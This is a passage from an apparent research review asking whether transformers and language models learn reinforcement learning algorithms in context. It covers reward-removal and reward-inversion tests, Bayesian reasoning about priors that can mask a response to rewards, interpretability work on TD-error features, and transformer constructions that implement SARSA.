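| Instructions | Explore, exploit or choose | Programming: none about using the scores; ScienceWorld: imitate high-return behaviour |
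| Rewards shown | After individual steps in Game of 24 and ScienceWorld | One total per attempt |
| Attempts in context | As many as fit, over 50 rounds or more | Usually 5 or 10 |
| Change to the rewards | All set to zero | Deleted, random or inverted |
| Measure in the reward tests | Best attempt so far | Average score of each attempt |

The number of attempts is a strong candidate. Performance fell when Song and colleagues kept only the last three attempts, so their method might also look weak with five. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that false labels do more harm as the number of examples grows. Giving a reward after each step could also matter, because a single total doesn't show which part of a failed attempt was good.

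The models may also differ in how well they follow instructions. Qwen-3.5-9B still repeated earlier programs about 30% of the time when the prompt told it to try a different direction. GPT-4.1 was evidently following the alternating instructions, since its success rate rose and fell with them. Kwon and colleagues state in their abstract that their result holds when the prompt asks the model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards, but in their discussion of limitations they say they report results only under standard prompts. They also note that they did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

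The two sets of results could both be right. GPT-4.1 may use detailed ratings when told to, while a smaller model given only a list of programs and scores mostly copies. The zero-reward test is only weak evidence that GPT-4.1 uses the ratings, because it doesn't show whether the model moves towards whatever the rewards favour.

### An experiment that would decide

The simplest next step is to add the missing condition to the original set-up. An experimenter could run the Game of 24 with GPT-4.1 and true ratings, save the context after 5, 20 and 50 attempts, and then invert, shuffle or delete the ratings in copies of each context. Only contexts with clearly different ratings would count. Success rates alone would be a poor measure, because a single answer without context is right only 6% of the time, which leaves little room for a drop. A better measure would be how often the next answer begins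 with the same first step as the attempt with the highest displayed rating. Repeating this with Qwen-3.5-9B, with and without the exploration and exploitation instructions, would show whether the model or the prompt explains the disagreement.

But GPT-4.1 can check its own arithmetic, so it may ignore ratings it can see are false. Hiding the target would prevent this. The model would again combine four numbers, but its reward would be minus the distance between its result and the hidden target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7, the same four attempts then fit two different targets equally well.

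| Attempt | Result | Reward if the target is 32 | Reward if the target is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 | 17 | −15 | −2 |
| 2 × 3 + 5 + 7 | 18 | −14 | −3 |
| 2 + 3 × 5 + 7 | 24 | −8 | −9 |
| 7 × 5 − 3 − 2 | 30 | −2 | −15 |

A model that learns from reward should give higher answers with the first set of rewards, where (2 + 3) × 5 + 7 gives exactly 32, and lower ones with the second, where 2 × (7 + 3) − 5 gives exactly 15. An imitator should give the same spread of answers with both. A model that only repeats its highest-rewarded attempt would answer 30 with the first set and 17 with the second, so answers of 32 and 15 would also show that the model had used the rewards to find better answers than any in its context.

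## What the results say about learned optimization

Reward interventions measure behaviour, but what makes a model a learned optimizer is the computation inside it. Getting from one to the other takes four claims:

1. The model's behaviour depends on the displayed reward.
2. When the displayed rewards change, the behaviour changes in the direction that raises them.
3. This also happens with reward patterns that never occurred in training.
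4. The computation behind the behaviour is a general improvement procedure.

Removing or shuffling the rewards in a fixed context tests the first claim. If the model's choices change, it is using the rewards, but it may only be confused. Relabelling a history with another goal or inverting the rewards of a two-armed bandit tests the second claim.

A learned reinforcement learning algorithm must depend on reward, but depending on reward isn't enough to show that a model has learned one. The goal-copying rule also passes the removal and relabelling tests.

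Testing the third claim requires rewards that weren't in the training data. Suppose a model trained on Dark Room, where every reward is 0 or 1, finds a cell that gives −1. A model that follows the rule "return to where the reward last differed from 0" would go back to that cell, while one that has learned to increase its reward would avoid it. Unfamiliar delays and irregular reversals also test this claim.

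Passing such a test doesn't establish the last claim, because a model could also pass by following a slightly longer rule, "return to positive rewards and avoid negative ones". A single test excludes only the rules that would fail it. Narrow rules become implausible when one model passes many different tests, each of which would require an extra rule that nothing in training would have taught.

Song and colleagues reach the last claim much faster. They take AD's success on the bandit with swapped arms to show that the models haven't just memorised the training tasks, and argue that the only plausible explanation left is that the forward pass implements some reinforcement learning algorithm. But a simple rule like trying each arm and keeping the best isn't memorisation either. If that rule counts as a reinforcement learning algorithm, their conclusion is probably true, but we can infer little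 from it about whether the models have learned anything general.

### When the rewards seem to have no effect

A model that doesn't use rewards can't be running a reinforcement learning algorithm on them. But a model could use rewards even if changing them makes no difference in one test, because the original rewards may have been uninformative or the altered ones too unfamiliar.

Strong prior beliefs can also hide a response. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with beliefs worth 50 earlier pulls of each arm, with 40 payouts for A and 10 for B. The context then contains $n$ pulls of each arm with inverted rewards, so A appears to pay 20% of the time and B 80%. The learner's estimates for A and B are on average

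$$\frac{40+0.2n}{50+n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10+0.8n}{50+n},$$

which are equal at $n = 50$. With 10 pulls of each arm, the learner still prefers A by 0.70 to 0.30, so its choice doesn't change, even though it has used every reward correctly. With 100 pulls of each, it prefers B by 0.60 to 0.40. An experimenter who tried only the shorter context would wrongly conclude that the rewards didn't matter.

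Language models can bring beliefs like these to a bandit because the arms have names and the prompt has a theme. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that such cues affect the models' choices even in simple settings, but it had too few repetitions for firm statistical conclusions. A model may also register the rewards without acting on them. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with bandits and simple games, and lists failure to act on existing knowledge among the main problems of language-model agents.

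Kwon and colleagues' nearly flat results are therefore good evidence that rewards contributed little on their tasks, but weaker evidence that the models can't learn from reward at all. Neutral names, longer contexts and action probabilities would all make a flat result more convincing.

### Improving at something other than reward

A model can use rewards accurately without acting to increase them. Whether an AD model increases reward depends on the algorithm it copies. If the source algorithm acted to lower reward, a well-trained copy would drive the displayed reward down too, and its training loss could be just as small. The copy's behavior would still depend on reward, and it might still run a general procedure.

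Language models are also trained on prediction, so they may be getting better in context at predicting what comes next rather than at pursuing reward. A simple bandit could separate the two. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.4, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. After equal numbers of pulls, a model that prefers predictable outcomes should choose A, while one that maximises average reward should choose B. Even a cautious method like LCB would usually choose B after enough pulls, because it penalises both arms equally for uncertainty when they have been pulled equally often.

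### How much each result should count

How much a result supports an explanation depends on how well the rival explanations predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader assigns a 10% probability to a learned optimizer, 60% to a narrow reward rule such as goal-copying, and 30% to explanations that don't involve reward. The experimenter removes the rewards and performance drops. This drop is certain under a learned optimizer or a narrow rule, and we assume it has a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of a learned optimizer rises only from 10% to 14%, while that of a narrow rule rises from 60% to 82%.

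Next, the model copes with a delay that was absent from its training. If a learned optimizer would do this half the time and anything else 5% of the time, success raises the probability of a learned optimizer from 14% to 61%. Failure would have lowered it only to 8%, because even a learned optimizer would often fail this test.

The following table gives rough judgments of the same kind for a distilled model.

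| Result | Change in belief in a learned optimizer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises with true rewards | Slightly towards | Goal-copying can produce the rise, and in many tasks so can replay or task recognition |
| Removing the rewards lowers the return | Slightly towards | Imitation doesn't predict this, but goal-copying does |
| Relabelled rewards send the model to the new goal | Slightly towards | Confusion can't explain this, but goal-copying can |
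| With balanced contexts and inverted rewards, the model almost always picks the worse arm | Moderately towards | It must weigh many rewards, since copying the latest one would give a weaker preference |
| The model makes the same mistakes as its source algorithm when rewards are shuffled | Moderately towards | Few simple rules would produce the same mistakes |
| The model handles a delay or an irregular reversal that was absent from training | Moderately to strongly towards | Rules based on the timing in the training data should fail |
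| The model learns a different kind of task | Strongly towards | A narrow rule for the training tasks has no reason to work |
| The model fails with an unfamiliar delay or task | Slightly away | Its training may not have prepared it for that input |
| False rewards have no effect where the answer is visible without them | Hardly any change | A good learner might make the same choice |
| False rewards have no effect where they are informative, familiar and needed | Strongly away | A reward-driven algorithm has to respond |

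These results aren't all independent evidence. For example, once a model has passed the removal test, passing the relabelling test adds little evidence against goal-copying. A balanced bandit or an unfamiliar delay would be a better second test.

### A mechanism that finds the reward

Looking inside a model can help when several explanations predict the same behaviour. The small DPT in *From Memories to Maps* seems to be an impressive learner. In grids with unfamiliar observations, it came close to the maximum return after seeing a single reward. Two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates each action's long-term value, did worse when trained on the same records. When the recorded path to the reward was roundabout, the DPT took a shortcut in over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random choice.

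The researchers looked for signs that the model was estimating values or planning a path, and found none. In the grids, a simple decoder could read the value of a state from the model's activity, but it worked better when value was based on straight-line distance to the goal than when it was based on the moves the agent could make. In the mazes, the decoder was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. A planner would need the steps between its position and the goal, but the model still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its attention to those steps.

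In the grids, the model appears to work out the agent's position and the goal's, then calculate the angle between them. Blocking second-layer attention to records near either position made its choices worse, which supports this account. In effect, the model copies the goal's location and heads towards it. It would pass a relabelling test, but it might well fail if a wall stood between the agent and the goal.

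The maze mechanism comes closer to credit assignment. The model seems to trace recorded moves back from the reward to the root of the maze and mark the ones on that path. To act, it checks whether its current state appears in a marked record. If so, it reads the correct move from that record, and otherwise it moves towards the root. The procedure is clever, but it depends on the maze having a root.

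The same training method produced different mechanisms for grids and mazes, which suggests that these models learn what their training tasks require. An AD model has a different training target, so it might learn something else.

### Attention heads that track reward

Song and colleagues looked for reward signals in the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the separate units that each weight the context differently. For each of 100 creative writing questions, they took five of the model's stories and randomly labelled each one with a reward of 1 or 10. They measured how much attention each head gave each story, then subtracted the attention it gave the same story when all the labels were 1.

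Of the 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers, 597 (29%) showed a statistically significant correlation between attention and reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Attention was higher for high-reward stories in 249 of the 597 and for low-reward stories in the other 348. Song and colleagues compare this with the way reinforcement learning uses both successes and failures.

Because the labels were random, the quality of the stories can't explain the correlation, so the experiment is good evidence that the labels changed the model's attention. But Song and colleagues did not disable any of these heads, so we don't know whether the heads affect what the model writes next. To test this, researchers could block the 597 combinations, then block the same number of others as a control, and check each time whether the next story still responds to the rewards.

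Many of the effects may also be tiny. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. Some heads might react to the number 10, whatever it measures. Writing the same numbers after a neutral word instead of "Reward" would test this.

A signal can be present in a model without affecting its output. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied steering vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a language model and use to influence its output. These vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing that information changed which structures the model preferred. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven learning from examples, but the model did not use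 those signals to produce its output.

### Error signals in language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, went beyond correlation by changing the signals they found. They searched Llama 3 70B for the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated long-term reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The error is positive when an action turns out better than expected. Q-learning works by adjusting its estimates to reduce this error.

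In the main task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode. The first choice determined the next state but earned nothing, and the second earned the reward. After seven episodes of random actions, Llama acted for 23 more and often learned the best path. A Q-learning model described its choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards, and far better than a model that repeated frequent actions, which did worse than chance.

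The evidence against simple repetition is therefore strong, but the evidence that Llama looked ahead to the second choice is weaker. Over 100 runs of up to 60 choices, the Q-learning model assigned on average only 2 or 3% more probability to each choice than the short-sighted model did.

Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less reward and behave less like a Q-learner, while removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama less like a Q-learner. This control is a little weak because such a feature might be inactive most of the time, so an equally active feature would be a better comparison.

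In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 by 5 grid. Its predictions were better when the context showed the agent's moves with their true rewards than when it showed the same moves with random rewards. Zeroing four features that resembled TD errors made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing control features made little difference.

A third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and predicted the next node. Its activity again contained features that resembled a TD error, this time an error in predicting which nodes would come up later. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest achievable accuracy was about 25%, because each step went to one of four neighbours at random.

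Llama therefore seems to use such error signals for prediction even when there is no reward, so finding one in a task with rewards doesn't establish that the model is pursuing reward. A more specific test would raise the feature's activation just after one action and check whether the model then chooses that action more often. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and don't know which circuits produce these signals.

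Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, later found that fewer than 1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it would solve a problem. Other neurons tracked changes in its chance of success as it reasoned. Setting the most predictive 1% of neurons in a single layer of a Qwen model to zero reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

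The reward in that study was the correctness of the model's own answer, and it never appeared in the context. The result therefore concerns something like confidence and doesn't show how a model responds to rewards it is shown. Xu and colleagues also call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually active ones.

### A transformer that improves a policy

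Another approach is to construct a transformer mathematically so that it carries out a known algorithm. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) does this for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. SARSA estimates the value of an action as $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and $w$ is a list of weights that the algorithm adjusts.

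The transformer receives a record of $n$ steps together with the current $w$. For each step $i$, the input contains the description $\phi_i$, the discounted description of the next state and action $\gamma\phi_i^+$, and the reward $r_{i+1}$. Attention first combines these with $w$ to give the TD error,

$$\delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma w^\top\phi_i^+ - w^\top\phi_i.$$

It then multiplies each error by the description of its step and adds the average to $w$:

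$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\delta_i\phi_i.$$

This is exactly SARSA's update with step size $\alpha$. Apart from an overall scale, the relevant attention weights need only the values 0, 1, −1 and $\alpha$. Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic, a method that adjusts a policy and its value estimates together.

They also trained transformers on 5,000 random tasks with nine states each. The learned weights matched the construction, again up to scale, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new tasks, the trained transformers improved policies about as well as the algorithms they had learned from.

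This is the clearest example of a trained transformer carrying out a policy improvement procedure, but the transformer had a lot of help. It was trained to output SARSA's own update, and its input already contained the quantities needed to compute it. Based on the paper's dimensions, only about 5,300 weights had to take the right values. An ordinary program stored the new $w$, chose the actions and collected the next record. An AD model is trained to predict actions from raw histories, so its training doesn't directly target such an update.

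The proof that training converges to the construction assumes linear attention, a simplified form, and applies only when the weights start close to the construction. In the experiments, a single standard softmax attention head did not match the algorithm. The transformer also did not recover the exact update when the actor-critic input contained raw policy features instead of precomputed terms.

Other constructions reduce some of these limits. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier one in which each layer performs one round of TD learning to evaluate a fixed policy, and *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this work to softmax attention. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) shows how two layers can implement a smoothed form of Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. These constructions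 show that a transformer can contain a learned optimizer, but only experiments on models trained with AD or ordinary language training can show whether those methods produce one.

### Keys and boxes

The critic who proposed the goal-copying rule in 2022 also said that there would be strong evidence of a fairly general learned algorithm if a model trained by AD on Dark Room could learn a clearly different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

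The plain copying rule fails this test because it leads straight to the box, which won't open without the key. A model could still pass by repeating a whole successful path, so the experimenter should start the next episode somewhere else and use a record with a roundabout route. A model that has learned the task should go to the key and then the box, without repeating the detours.

Laskin and colleagues' own Dark Key-to-Door experiments don't meet this criterion, because the models were trained on that environment. The Vintix model's partial success at unlocking a door doesn't meet it either, because that task used the same robot arm as much of the model's training and so was a smaller change than moving from Dark Room to keys and boxes.

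Liang and Lai come closer in one respect, because their SARSA transformer handled a new task without further training. The task, walking an agent around a cliff, was quite different from the random tasks it had trained on. The transformer matched SARSA's results to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. But they had trained it to output SARSA's updates, whereas the critic asked whether predicting a learner's actions would be enough.

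Llama's success in the two-choice task is harder to classify. Nobody trained it specifically for that task, but its training text may have described many similar ones, so we can't tell how new the task was to the model.

No AD model appears to have met the criterion yet. A failure would be less informative than a success, because training only on Dark Room doesn't prepare a model for such a task. Training on a dozen kinds of small task and holding out one whole kind would make either result more informative.
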